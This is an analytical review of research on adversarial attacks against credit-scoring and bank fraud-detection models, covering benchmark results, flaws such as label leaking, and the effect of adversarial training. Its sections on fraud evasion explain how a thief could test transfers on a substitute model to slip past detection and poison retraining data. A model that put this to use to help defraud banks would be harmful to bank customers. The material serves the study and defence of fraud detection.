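If every possible lie would raise the model's risk estimate, a borrower can submit an honest application instead. A competent attack on bad loans therefore lowers each loan's estimated risk or leaves it unchanged, while the good loans keep their scores. As a result, the model can't catch more defaults or rank them better under attack than it does on honest applications. Melo and colleagues make this point about their fraud model, whose performance under attack can be at most its performance on clean data.

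If a model scores higher under attack than on clean records, the test is faulty. Both scores have to come from the same model, because adversarial training can also change clean performance. The simplest cause is an attack program that keeps alterations even when they improve the model's score. Including the original record among the attacker's options fixes this.

Label leaking, in which the alteration reveals the true label, is harder to spot. Suppose many applicants have a card balance of exactly zero. FGSM lowers the scaled balance to −0.1 for defaulters, to make them look safer, and raises it to 0.1 for good borrowers. A model trained on these records can learn that a negative balance means default. It will then do very well in a test that uses FGSM but be no more robust against real applicants, who can't report a negative balance.

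Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the model correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the version made without it. The effect can be less obvious than it was in their photograph classifier. In an older digit-recognition network, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, but the attack caused so many other errors that nobody had noticed. Accuracy on adversarial examples can therefore be overstated even when it is lower than accuracy on clean data.

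One recommendation is to replace the true label with the model's own prediction when computing a one-step attack. That may not be enough, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy on attacked images even when the attack didn't use true labels. For networks trained on one-step attacks, a small step in the direction meant to cause an error sometimes made the image easier to classify, so attacks with many steps are a safer choice for testing.

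The problem may also affect credit research. In the Lending Club study by Niewzwaag and colleagues, a logistic regression trained on FGSM examples had a ROC AUC of 0.947 under FGSM, while an ordinary one had an AUC of 0.905 on clean loans.

### FraudBench and the rules for a valid record

FraudBench, which Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, tests how much the result of a robustness test depends on how the researcher enforces the rules for a valid record. It uses four public datasets, which cover Lending Club loans, online payments from the IEEE-CIS contest, simulated card payments from Sparkov, and card payments from CCFD, very few of which are fraudulent. The models are a neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble of different kinds of model.

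The main attack is CAPGD, with ten steps and a limit of 0.1 standard deviations per feature. Zeng and colleagues run it on the neural network in four ways:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules.
- **Filtered:** the attack ignores the rules, and the researchers remove invalid records afterwards.
- **Repaired:** the program corrects the record after every step.
- **Repaired and masked:** the program also blocks changes to fields outside the attacker's control.

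The table shows averages over three training runs for a network without any defence. A "valid success" is an altered record that obeys all the rules and changes the model's decision.

| Dataset and clean PR-AUC | Version of the attack | PR-AUC under attack | Valid records | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, 0.308 | Unconstrained | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| | Filtered | 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 |
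| | Repaired | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
| | Repaired and masked | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, 0.433 | Unconstrained | 0.075 | 0% | 0 |
| | Filtered | 0.433 | 100% | 0 |
| | Repaired | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 |
| | Repaired and masked | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Sparkov, 0.626 | Unconstrained | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |
| | Filtered | 0.626 | 100% | 0 |
| | Repaired | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 |
| | Repaired and masked | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 |

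Zeng and colleagues define no rules for CCFD, so filtering makes no difference there. The attack lowered PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 but changed no decisions.

The filtered results misleadingly make all three networks in the table look almost perfectly safe. The 3.7 successes on Lending Club data only reflect how rarely the attack produces a valid loan by luck.

The filtered PR-AUC figures also need care. Zeng and colleagues say they compute them on the valid altered records, but IEEE-CIS and Sparkov had none. The reported scores equal the clean scores, so the program presumably replaced the invalid records with the originals. This would also explain why 99.8% of the filtered Lending Club records are valid when a filter should leave only valid ones, since a few of the original loans may break the rules themselves.

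### Why the mask helps on one dataset and hurts on another

Adding the mask increased the number of valid successes on Lending Club from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 but cut it on IEEE-CIS from 93.7 to 4.3. The increase seems odd because the mask gives the attacker fewer options.

FraudBench also reports the share of changed decisions that came from valid records, so the total number of changed decisions can be calculated. On Lending Club, repair alone changed about 2,830 decisions, 73% of them with valid records. With the mask, the total was 2,832, all with valid records, so the mask hardly weakened the attack. The repair step corrects the instalment but doesn't enforce every other rule, so an attack that can edit credit-bureau fields may leave an applicant with more open accounts than total accounts. Once the mask freezes those fields, the attack can't break the rules that link them.

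On IEEE-CIS, the mask reduced the number of changed decisions from about 198 to four. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to the features each model relies on. Borrowers control several fields that matter to the loan model, such as income, loan amount and term. Much of the information that identifies fraud in IEEE-CIS is in the payment platform's own risk features, which a fraudster can't edit.

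That is encouraging for payment fraud, but the figure of 4.3 depends on a mask that Zeng and colleagues call conservative. A mask keeps a feature fixed, but the Feedzai study showed that a fraudster can change many computed features without editing them directly, for example by switching to another stolen card. A bank that freezes its internal features in a test may therefore miss some of the easiest ways to evade its model.

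PR-AUC and the number of successful attacks can also lead to different conclusions, because an attack succeeds only if the score crosses the decision threshold, while PR-AUC falls whenever frauds drop in the ranking. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with clean PR-AUC and the share of altered records that are valid.

### Which kind of model looks most robust

CAPGD only works on models with gradients, so FraudBench compares model types using Square Attack, which tries random changes and measures their effect on the model's score. Each table cell shows PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, followed by PR-AUC after filtering.

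| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |
| CCFD | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network is the most robust model under the unconstrained attack and the least robust after filtering, while XGBoost moves from last to first. On Lending Club, the most robust model changes from XGBoost to the ensemble. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the choice of test can determine which model a bank selects.

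But neither ranking is a good guide for a bank. The unconstrained ranking includes records that could never exist. The filtered ranking is probably little more than a comparison of clean performance, because the neural network's scores after filtering are within 0.003 of its clean scores on the three datasets with rules. The comparison of model types also leaves out the repaired and masked version of Square Attack, which a bank with boosted trees would most want to see.

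Zeng and colleagues also ran a partial check with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's decisions. On CCFD, XGBoost looked very robust under Square Attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.774, but its PR-AUC under HopSkipJump was 0.002. HopSkipJump looks for the nearest record that changes the decision and has no fixed limit on distance, so it may have made larger changes. Even so, the gap is too wide to call this model robust based on Square Attack alone. On Lending Club, the two attacks gave similar PR-AUCs, 0.179 and 0.185, though HopSkipJump was run there only once.

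### The defences compared

FraudBench tests two defences for the neural network, adversarial training with CAPGD and a form of clipping that uses z-scores to limit values unusually far from the average. The table also includes the ensemble for comparison. The attack is repaired and masked, except on CCFD, which has no rules.

| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Clipping, attacked | Ensemble, attacked |
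|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training gave the neural network its best score under attack on every dataset except CCFD, where the network scored slightly worse than it did with no defence. That difference means very little because the scores varied widely between the three runs, with standard deviations above 0.2.

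Clipping didn't help anywhere, which isn't surprising because changing an ordinary value by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely makes it extreme. Clipping may even hurt if extreme values, such as very large payments, are a sign of fraud.

The ensemble did best on CCFD and very poorly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Combining models doesn't make them robust if they share a weakness, or if attacking one of them is enough to shift the combined score. The ensemble's results aren't directly comparable with the neural network's. CAPGD relies on gradients, which XGBoost doesn't provide, so the attack on the ensemble probably worked differently.

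The ensemble's scores also show a weakness in the tests. On IEEE-CIS, the ensemble scored 0.063 under the unconstrained Square Attack but only 0.030 in the defence comparison, where the attacker had to obey the rules and the mask. An unconstrained attacker can make any change a constrained one can, so the best unconstrained attack must do at least as much damage as the best constrained one. Unless the budgets differed, Square Attack failed to find much stronger alterations.

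### How low can PR-AUC go?

On Lending Club, the network's PR-AUC under attack is 0.105, whether or not the attack follows the rules. This is much worse than random guessing, which would score about 0.20 because about 20% of the loans are bad.

Even the worst possible ranking has a PR-AUC above zero. Take 1,000 loans, of which 200 defaulted, and suppose the model ranks all 800 good loans as riskier than every default. A bank working down the list finds no defaults among the first 800 loans. After 900 loans it has found 100, a precision of 11%, and at the end it has found all 200, a precision of 20%. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, give a formula for the area under this curve. If π is the share of bad cases,

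lowest PR-AUC = 1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π.

The result is 0.107 for π = 0.20 and 0.105 for π = 0.196. The attack on Lending Club has thus almost completely reversed the ranking, placing nearly every default below nearly every good loan.

To reverse the ranking completely by altering only defaulters, an attack would have to make the riskiest defaulter look safer than the safest good borrower. Borrowers who can shift only a few figures by a tenth of a standard deviation are very unlikely to manage this. Reversal is much easier if the attack also makes good borrowers look riskier. Suppose a defaulter has a logit of 0.6, a good borrower has −0.2, and the attack can move either by 0.5. Altering only the defaulter lowers that logit to 0.1, which is still riskier than −0.2. Altering both also raises the good borrower's logit to 0.3, which flips the order.

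FraudBench seems to have altered the records of both good borrowers and defaulters. Its procedure attacks labelled test records without limiting the attack to defaults, and it counts any changed decision as a success. The 2,832.3 successes may therefore include many good borrowers whose altered applications were refused. Simonetto and colleagues and Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only bad loans and frauds.

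If so, 0.105 overstates the damage dishonest borrowers could do, and the rise from 0.105 to 0.316 overstates how much adversarial training helps against them. FraudBench's figure is still valid as a stress test of the network, but a lender shouldn't use it to estimate losses.

### The missing clean score

On Lending Club, the defended network scored 0.316 under attack, which is higher than the ordinary network's 0.308 on clean loans. The same happened on IEEE-CIS, where the attack lowered the ordinary network's PR-AUC by 0.021, from 0.433 to 0.412, but adversarial training raised the attacked score by 0.041. If a defence recovers more than the attack took away, either it also improves the model in some other way or the test is faulty.

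The defended network's clean score would help to show which, but the defence comparison gives only scores under attack. In a sound test, that clean score must be at least 0.316 on Lending Club and 0.453 on IEEE-CIS. This is possible, as Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can improve clean performance when a model has overfitted its training data. With only three runs, the difference on IEEE-CIS is also small enough to be chance.

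If the clean scores were lower than the attacked ones, label leaking would be a likely explanation, since the attack seems to push defaults and good loans in opposite directions. CAPGD takes ten steps, which makes leaking less likely than with FGSM but doesn't rule it out. A weak attack could also inflate the attacked scores, as it did for the VIME network. Zeng and colleagues compare their benchmark with the broader *TabularBench* (2024), which uses the stronger combined attack CAA, but they leave a comparison with CAA to future work.

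Adversarial training probably does make networks more robust on Lending Club, because Simonetto and colleagues also found this benefit when they attacked only bad loans. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Researchers could estimate it far better by rerunning FraudBench's attack on defaults alone, adding the CAA attack and publishing the defended network's clean PR-AUC.

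## Results in credit scoring

Results on adversarial training in credit scoring differ widely. Depending on the study, the trained model performs better under attack than on honest applications, barely improves, or goes from catching none of the dishonest defaulters to catching 63% of them. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers prepared the loan data and ran the attacks.

### The Twente comparison

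In September 2026, Niewzwaag and colleagues at the University of Twente published a comparison based on a file of 396,030 Lending Club loans. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers of 150 units, and a transformer, a type of network that learns how its inputs relate to one another. After they removed records with missing or implausible values, each test fold had about 62,600 loans.

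Each model was trained in six versions: one on clean loans only, four that each added adversarial examples from a single attack, and one that added examples from all four attacks. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise, and they could change only mutable features. In each adversarial version, 80% of the training examples were clean and 20% were adversarial.

The table gives ROC AUC on clean loans and under three of the attacks. For these models, scores under PGD were within 0.003 of those under FGSM.

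| Model | Training | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| | FGSM | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
| | DeepFool | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.858 |
| | Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| | FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
| | DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.853 |
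| | Mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| | FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| | DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| | Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The ordinary models' ROC AUC fell by only 0.02 to 0.05 under attack, but a lender using them would have missed many more defaults. The ordinary logistic regression caught 75.8% of defaults on clean loans, 65.0% under FGSM and 56.2% under DeepFool. DeepFool reduced the share of defaults caught more than it reduced ROC AUC, probably because it moves defaulters only just past the cut-off, which changes the decision without changing the ranking much.

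Adversarial training appears to do far more than repair this damage. After FGSM training, the logistic regression scored 0.947 under FGSM, well above its clean score of 0.898, though it did slightly worse than the ordinary model under noise. The transformer with mixed training scored 0.979 under FGSM and 0.875 under noise, and its clean score hardly changed. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that mixed training gives the most balanced protection. Small differences between the networks mean little, because the neural network with mixed training scored 0.912 under FGSM in the main results but 0.943 in a second set of results in the paper's appendix.

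On clean loans, adversarial training lowered no model's ROC AUC by more than 0.006. FGSM training raised the transformer's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6%, but reduced the share of defaults it caught from 75.9% to 68.4%. In each test fold, that means about 900 more missed defaults and about 2,300 more good borrowers approved. A lender could have achieved much the same result by moving the ordinary model's cut-off.

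### Why the scores rise under attack

A competent attack can't make a model catch more defaults than it does on unaltered applications, so something else must explain the scores of 0.947 and above. FraudBench's Lending Club results were similarly puzzling, but here the published figures show more of the cause.

The ordinary logistic regression approved 83.9% of repaid loans both before and after the FGSM attack, and the FGSM-trained version approved 86.0% both times. DeepFool and PGD also left these figures unchanged, so the gradient attacks must have altered only the defaults. That is a sensible way to model dishonest borrowers, but it means that any trace of the alteration identifies a default. The FGSM-trained model caught more defaulters after the attack (86.8%) than when the same defaulters applied honestly (71.0%).

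Niewzwaag and colleagues give a similar explanation. FGSM and PGD change the mutable features by a fixed amount, which shifts the data in a way the trained model learns to recognise, so altered defaults become easier to separate from repaid loans. They add that the attack changes only a few features, which limits the shift and keeps the scores below 1.

This is probably right, but it also implies that the researchers computed the attack for a different model, most likely the ordinary one. A logistic regression has one fixed weight for each feature, so an FGSM attack computed for the model being tested and aimed at approval always lowers the estimated risk of the defaulters it alters. The share of defaults caught could then only fall or stay the same, not rise by 16 percentage points. The paper describes evaluating each trained model on five test sets, which is consistent with this explanation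 if the researchers made those sets once and reused them.

Suppose the ordinary model has a weight of 3 on card utilisation, so the attack lowers the borrower's reported utilisation from 0.5 to 0.4. After training on many altered defaults, the model may treat low utilisation as a mild sign of default, with a weight of −1. The same attack now raises the borrower's default logit by 0.1. A borrower who understood the new model would overstate utilisation instead, but the results don't include that attack.

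The very high scores therefore don't show that the models can resist an adaptive attack. The figures for the ordinary models are more trustworthy because performance falls as expected.

Some of the gains from DeepFool training are believable, but even those need checking with new attacks. DeepFool makes the smallest change that would reverse each decision, so the size of the change varies between borrowers. Niewzwaag and colleagues therefore argue that the gains reflect a stronger model, not recognition of a fixed pattern. The best support comes from the two networks trained on DeepFool and tested on FGSM. They scored 0.888 and 0.894, compared with 0.873 and 0.868 for the ordinary versions, and stayed below their own clean scores. But the logistic regression trained on DeepFool scored 0.918 under FGSM, above its clean score of 0.901, so DeepFool training doesn't rule out pattern recognition.

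The finding of weak transfer to noise also remains valid, because the noise alters repaid loans as well as defaults and so doesn't reveal which loans defaulted. Models trained on FGSM or PGD scored between 0.852 and 0.861 under noise, slightly below the ordinary models' 0.855 to 0.864. Training on noise raised the two networks' scores under noise by 0.015 to 0.018 but made them no better against FGSM.

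### Zip codes that may reveal the outcome

Even on clean data, the Twente models' scores are suspiciously high. They all scored about 0.90, whereas Simonetto and colleagues obtained between 0.709 and 0.722 from five kinds of neural network trained on loans from the same lender. XGBoost reached only 0.723. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data leak the outcome, which makes prediction trivial.

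The borrower's address is the likely source of a leak. *Predicting Loan Repayment* (2024), an online guide to building a credit model, almost certainly uses the same file as the Twente researchers, because the number of loans and the proportions of missing values match. According to the guide's list of fields, Lending Club's data gives only the first three digits of a zip code, but the file contains full street addresses with five-digit codes. These addresses must be artificial, because two of the first five loans have the zip code 05113, one in South Dakota and the other in West Virginia.

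An artificial zip code should be unrelated to whether the borrower repaid, but Niewzwaag and colleagues still gave the zip codes to their models. The other fields in the file are ordinary application and credit-history data. Most are only weakly related to default, and none obviously explains such a high score.

It is possible to estimate how large the leak would have to be. Suppose that a share *s* of defaulters have zip codes found only among defaults, and the same share of good borrowers have codes found only among repaid loans. Suppose also that the model ranks all other loans with a ROC AUC of 0.72, the usual figure for this lender. The model can then misrank a default and a repaid loan only if neither has a revealing code, so

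ROC AUC = 1 − (1 − *s*)² × (1 − 0.72).

A share of about 41% is enough to produce the logistic regression's 0.904. The first five loans fit this pattern, since both loans with zip code 05113 were repaid and the only default has a zip code that none of the others share. Five loans are far too few to prove the pattern, but anyone with the file could confirm it or rule it out by counting the defaults for each zip code.

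If there is a leak, it also hides much of the damage from the attacks. FGSM can't switch a borrower to another zip code with a budget of 0.1, so defaulters with revealing codes would remain easy to catch. Among the other defaulters, the share caught by the ordinary logistic regression would fall from roughly 59% to 40%, and ROC AUC from 0.72 to about 0.60. A bank without such a leak would likely see drops in performance closer to these than to those in the table.

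### The Prosper loans

Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another US lending platform. This dataset is much smaller, with about 3,900 loans in each test fold, and has the borrower's state instead of a zip code. Clean scores were between 0.70 and 0.71, which is close to what other researchers find for Lending Club. The table shows the neural network's ROC AUC.

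| Training | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.545 | 0.690 |
| FGSM | 0.705 | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.697 |
| DeepFool | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.690 |
| Mixed | 0.699 | 0.761 | 0.759 | 0.691 |

The attacks did much more damage here. DeepFool left the ordinary network only slightly better than random guessing, which suggests that the small performance losses on Lending Club understated the risk.

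Niewzwaag and colleagues take the similar pattern on Prosper as evidence that their findings generalise. But the implausible rise in score under attack also recurs, so the second experiment may simply have the same flaw as the first. The Prosper results also weaken the case for DeepFool, because the network trained on DeepFool scored 0.756 under DeepFool, far above its clean score of 0.697, and so seems to have learned to recognise these alterations too.

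The results for the logistic regression and the transformer were more believable. FGSM training raised the logistic regression's score under FGSM from 0.666 to 0.701 and the transformer's from 0.643 to 0.712. These new scores are slightly above the models' clean scores of 0.695 and 0.699, but only by about as much as scores vary between test folds. The results may reflect a real recovery or a weaker form of the same problem.

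Noise lowered the ordinary models' scores by at most 0.008 on Prosper, compared with about 0.04 on Lending Club. The noise attack can swap a borrower's zip code for another, so a leak would explain why it did more harm on Lending Club. It would also partly explain the poor transfer to noise there, because training on altered incomes and debts could do little to protect a model against scrambled zip codes.

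### Better calibration without a smaller gap

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) found a much smaller benefit. The main experiment trains a neural network with two hidden layers on credit default data. The attack, ten-step PGD, changes each feature by up to 0.05 in scaled units, and the defence generates new adversarial examples at every training step.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
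|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, clean | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| ROC AUC under PGD | 0.658 | 0.666 |
| Fall under PGD | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Calibration error under PGD | 0.081 | about 0.03 |

Adversarial training raised the ROC AUC scores with and without the attack by 0.008 each, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The network became slightly better at ranking borrowers but was no less affected by the attack. The improvement could also be due to chance. Baviskar reports that the damage from the attack is statistically significant but doesn't report a significance test for the improvement.

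Calibration improved much more. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the borrowers given a 10% risk of default do default. To measure calibration error, the researcher groups borrowers by predicted risk, compares each group's average prediction with its actual default rate, and averages the differences. Under attack, the error was about eight percentage points for the ordinary network and about three for the adversarially trained network. Even on clean loans, the ordinary network's error was 4.5 points.

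A model can become better calibrated without getting better at ranking borrowers by risk. If it predicted the average default rate for every applicant, it would have almost no calibration error but would rank them no better than chance. The trained network would therefore help a lender estimate total losses or set interest rates under this attack, but it would help much less in deciding whom to refuse.

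Baviskar also estimates that the attack raises the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 units. Expected loss is each borrower's probability of default multiplied by the amount owed and the share of it that the lender would lose, summed over all borrowers. This attack tries to cause any kind of error, so it makes good borrowers look riskier and defaulters look safer. If the calculation uses the network's own risk estimates, the increase probably comes from the good borrowers. Applicants who lied to get a loan would lower the estimated loss while raising the real loss, so the 5% isn't a forecast of what they would cost a lender.

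The paper probably overstates the attack's effect on ROC AUC for the same reason. It also doesn't name its credit dataset, and one entry in its reference list has a placeholder instead of an identifying number. These problems make the study weak evidence on its own, though its modest result is consistent with the limit set by performance on clean data.

### Stronger attacks on Lending Club loans

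Older experiments provide better evidence that adversarial training can work on credit data. In their 2024 benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues prepared the Lending Club data themselves and removed every field that a lender wouldn't have when the borrower applied. They trained on about 915,000 loans and kept 305,000 for testing. They altered only bad loans, using the combined attack CAA.

The table shows the share of bad loans that each network caught before and after the attack. The last two columns show results for adversarial training combined with artificial loans from either CTGAN, which is a GAN, or TVAE, a generator that learns to compress and reconstruct real records.

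| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with CTGAN loans | Adversarial training with TVAE loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 7.9% | 73.9% → 70.3% | 79.5% → 78.5% | 68.7% → 66.5% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 0.0% | 69.5% → 63.0% | 73.7% → 54.3% | 67.0% → 64.3% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 2.4% | 65.5% → 10.4% | 78.9% → 76.8% | 67.8% → 66.1% |
| STG | 66.4% → 53.6% | 15.6% → 12.1% | 82.0% → 81.2% | 68.9% → 67.8% |
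| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

RLN gives the clearest evidence of a benefit. Adversarial training raised the share of bad loans it caught under attack from zero to 63.0%, while its clean ROC AUC fell only from 0.719 to 0.716. Results for honest applicants barely changed, so the improvement didn't come from refusing many more people. Unlike the Twente models, RLN also caught fewer bad loans under attack than on clean data, which is the expected result.

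Adversarial training alone worked well for only two of the five networks. VIME remained easy to fool, STG missed most bad loans even without an attack, and TabNet stopped flagging loans altogether. TabNet's ROC AUC on clean data was still 0.656, so it could still rank borrowers to some extent, but all its risk estimates were below the cut-off. A bank that monitored only ROC AUC wouldn't notice that such a model was approving everyone.

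Adding artificial loans to adversarial training made VIME and STG usable. All six methods of generating the loans raised the share of bad loans VIME caught under attack to at least 52.9%. But RLN did worse with five of the six methods than with adversarial training alone, and TabNet remained unusable.

The benchmark's robustness score counts only bad loans, so a network can raise it by rejecting more applicants. The CTGAN results, which look best, are therefore partly misleading. In one extreme case, TabNet trained with artificial loans from the generator GOGGLE caught 100% of bad loans under attack because it rejected every applicant.

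Calculations from the published accuracy and recall figures show that, excluding TabNet, the ordinary networks refused 36 to 38% of good borrowers, while the adversarially trained networks with CTGAN loans refused 46 to 58%. The three networks that look most robust in the table classified only 50 to 54% of all clean loans correctly. Approving every loan would have been correct 80% of the time but would have caught no defaults.

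The increase in refusals is too small to explain the whole benefit of adversarial training. With ordinary training and CTGAN loans, VIME refused about 48% of good borrowers and caught only 1.8% of bad loans under attack. Adversarial training raised the share of good borrowers refused to 53% and the share of bad loans caught to 76.8%.

TVAE looks like a better choice than CTGAN for a lender. The four working networks that were adversarially trained with synthetic loans from TVAE caught 64 to 68% of bad loans under attack and refused about 38 to 40% of good borrowers, only slightly more than the ordinary networks did. Their ROC AUC on clean data fell by 0.003 to 0.015. CTGAN, which Simonetto and colleagues rank first for clean performance, lowered the ordinary networks' ROC AUC on the credit data, and its advantage came from flagging more loans.

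These results cover only neural networks and one limit on the size of the attack. XGBoost had the highest clean ROC AUC on these loans, but the benchmark doesn't test it under attack, so a bank that scores applicants with boosted trees can't tell from these figures how much adversarial training would help.

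## Results in bank fraud detection

Adversarial training has had very uneven results in fraud detection. In the most detailed simulation, it cut thefts from a bank's customers by more than 90% for some models and by almost nothing for others. Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano based the simulation on records of real bank transfers and counted the losses in euros. Unlike most of the credit studies, the simulation included tree-based models such as XGBoost and random forests.

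### Frauds rehearsed on a substitute model

The Milan group first measured evasion attacks on fraud models without a defence. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) assume a thief has taken over a customer's online banking. The thief can see the customer's past month of transfers and has older bank records, which are enough to train a substitute for the bank's fraud model. The thief tests possible transfers on the substitute and makes only those it accepts.

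These attacks vary only the amount and timing of each transfer. The program recalculates every other feature from the customer's history, so each fraudulent transfer is one the account could really make.

The researchers tested the detectors on about 471,000 genuine transfers from 2014 and 2015, plus artificial frauds designed with banking experts. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers. The table shows the share of ordinary artificial frauds each detector caught and the share of rehearsed frauds it missed. The ranges cover three scenarios, from many transfers of €2,500 to a few of €15,000.

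| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Rehearsed frauds missed, black-box | Rehearsed frauds missed, gray-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 52–65% |
| Random forest with anomaly detector | 90% | 54–84% | 64–90% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80–87% | 73–93% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 85–93% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Banksealer | 12% | 75–95% | not tested |

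Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rate as 60 to 100%, although a few results were lower. The rates near 100% are less meaningful than they seem, because logistic regression also missed more than half of the ordinary frauds. Banksealer, a system the partner bank was using, caught only 12% of them. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated foreign connections as suspicious. The results for the random forest and XGBoost are more worrying because both caught ordinary fraud very well.

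Knowing which features the bank used hardly helped gray-box attackers. Full knowledge necessarily raised the evasion rate to 100% for every detector, because the attacker had an exact copy of the bank's model and skipped any transfer it would flag. In the scenario with the largest transfers, the attacker with full knowledge stole €7.7 million from customers protected by the random forest, while the attacker with no knowledge of the model stole €8.1 million. The fully informed attacker was never caught but made fewer transfers.

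In the black-box tests, the random forest missed most of the transfers but flagged at least one in 68 to 93% of the attacks on individual customers. Carminati and colleagues consider the risk of being caught too high for most criminals, who would also struggle to obtain a bank's records.

### How missed frauds become training data

A bank must periodically retrain its fraud model because customers' habits change. If it labels new transfers using the model's own decisions, every fraud the model misses enters the training data as a genuine transfer. A thief who evades the model then also poisons its training data, without access to the bank's database.

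None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops lets a model learn continuously, but periodic retraining also feeds new transactions back into the model. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, retraining every one or two weeks and giving recent transfers extra weight. In each simulation, a thief targeted 30 customers for two months and tried to steal more over time.

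A missed fraud also changes the customer's own history. If a customer has made ten transfers averaging €300 and a fraudulent one of €900 goes through, the average rises to €355, so a second transfer of €900 is 2.5 times the average instead of three times. The thief's account is also no longer a new recipient. These features change even if the bank doesn't retrain its model.

Early detection therefore prevents losses far larger than the first theft. If a thief took €500 in the first week and increased the amount by 80% a week, the total after eight weeks would be about €68,000, of which only €1,400 would be taken in the first two weeks. Growth of 80% is realistic for this simulation, where average weekly increases without a defence ranged from 21% to 128% in the black-box and gray-box tests.

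The published poisoning rates imply that, in the black-box tests, an average of 70 to 103 mislabelled frauds, depending on the detector, entered a dataset of about 476,000 transfers. So few records may not have changed the model much for customers in general, and some of the growth in thefts probably came from the victims' altered histories. Paladini and colleagues didn't run the same attack against a bank that never retrains, which would have separated the two effects. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made little difference, except that a fully informed thief stole almost twice as much from customers protected by the neural network.

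### Training on evasive transfers in advance

The countermeasure gives the model examples of evasive fraud before any thief tries it. At each retraining, the bank takes four steps:

1. It trains the model as usual, including any artificial frauds left over from earlier rounds.
2. It picks recent genuine transfers at random and turns them into artificial frauds. The amount and time stay the same, while the recipient's account, the internet connection and similar details change.
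3. It recalculates the features from the customer's history and scores each artificial fraud with the model from step 1. It keeps only the ones that the model wrongly accepts.
4. It puts these in place of the original transfers, labels them as fraud and trains the model again.

In one example, a customer sent €3,100 to an Italian account one evening in October 2014. The artificial version has the same amount and time, but the money goes to a Spanish account and the request comes from a different IP address. The idea is that a careful thief can imitate the amount and timing of a customer's payments but has to send the money to a new account.

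From the second round on, some of the artificial frauds imitate repeated thefts from the same customer. The program calculates that customer's history as if the bank had accepted the earlier frauds, so the model also trains on the later stages of an attack.

Unlike standard adversarial training, the method starts with genuine transfers. Changing the recipient turns a transfer into a theft, so its true label also changes. The method also needs no gradient, so it suits boosted trees.

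In the retraining loop, the countermeasure mainly stops frauds from entering the data with the wrong label. For XGBoost in the black-box tests, it reduced the number of these mislabelled frauds from about 100 to three and the typical time to detection from 11 days to three. But the method doesn't find or relabel frauds that are already in the data. When a thief got past the defended support vector machine (a model that separates the two classes with a straight boundary), thefts sometimes grew faster from week to week than they did without the defence.

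### Money stolen with and without the countermeasure

The table shows the average amount stolen in each two-month attack, in thousands of euros, before and after the bank adopted the countermeasure. Each figure is an average across three strategies, from cautious to greedy, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 187 → 1 | 158 → 0 | 424 → 102 |
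| Random forest | 55 → 4 | 81 → 14 | 294 → 89 |
| Support vector machine | 291 → 25 | 251 → 36 | 920 → 247 |
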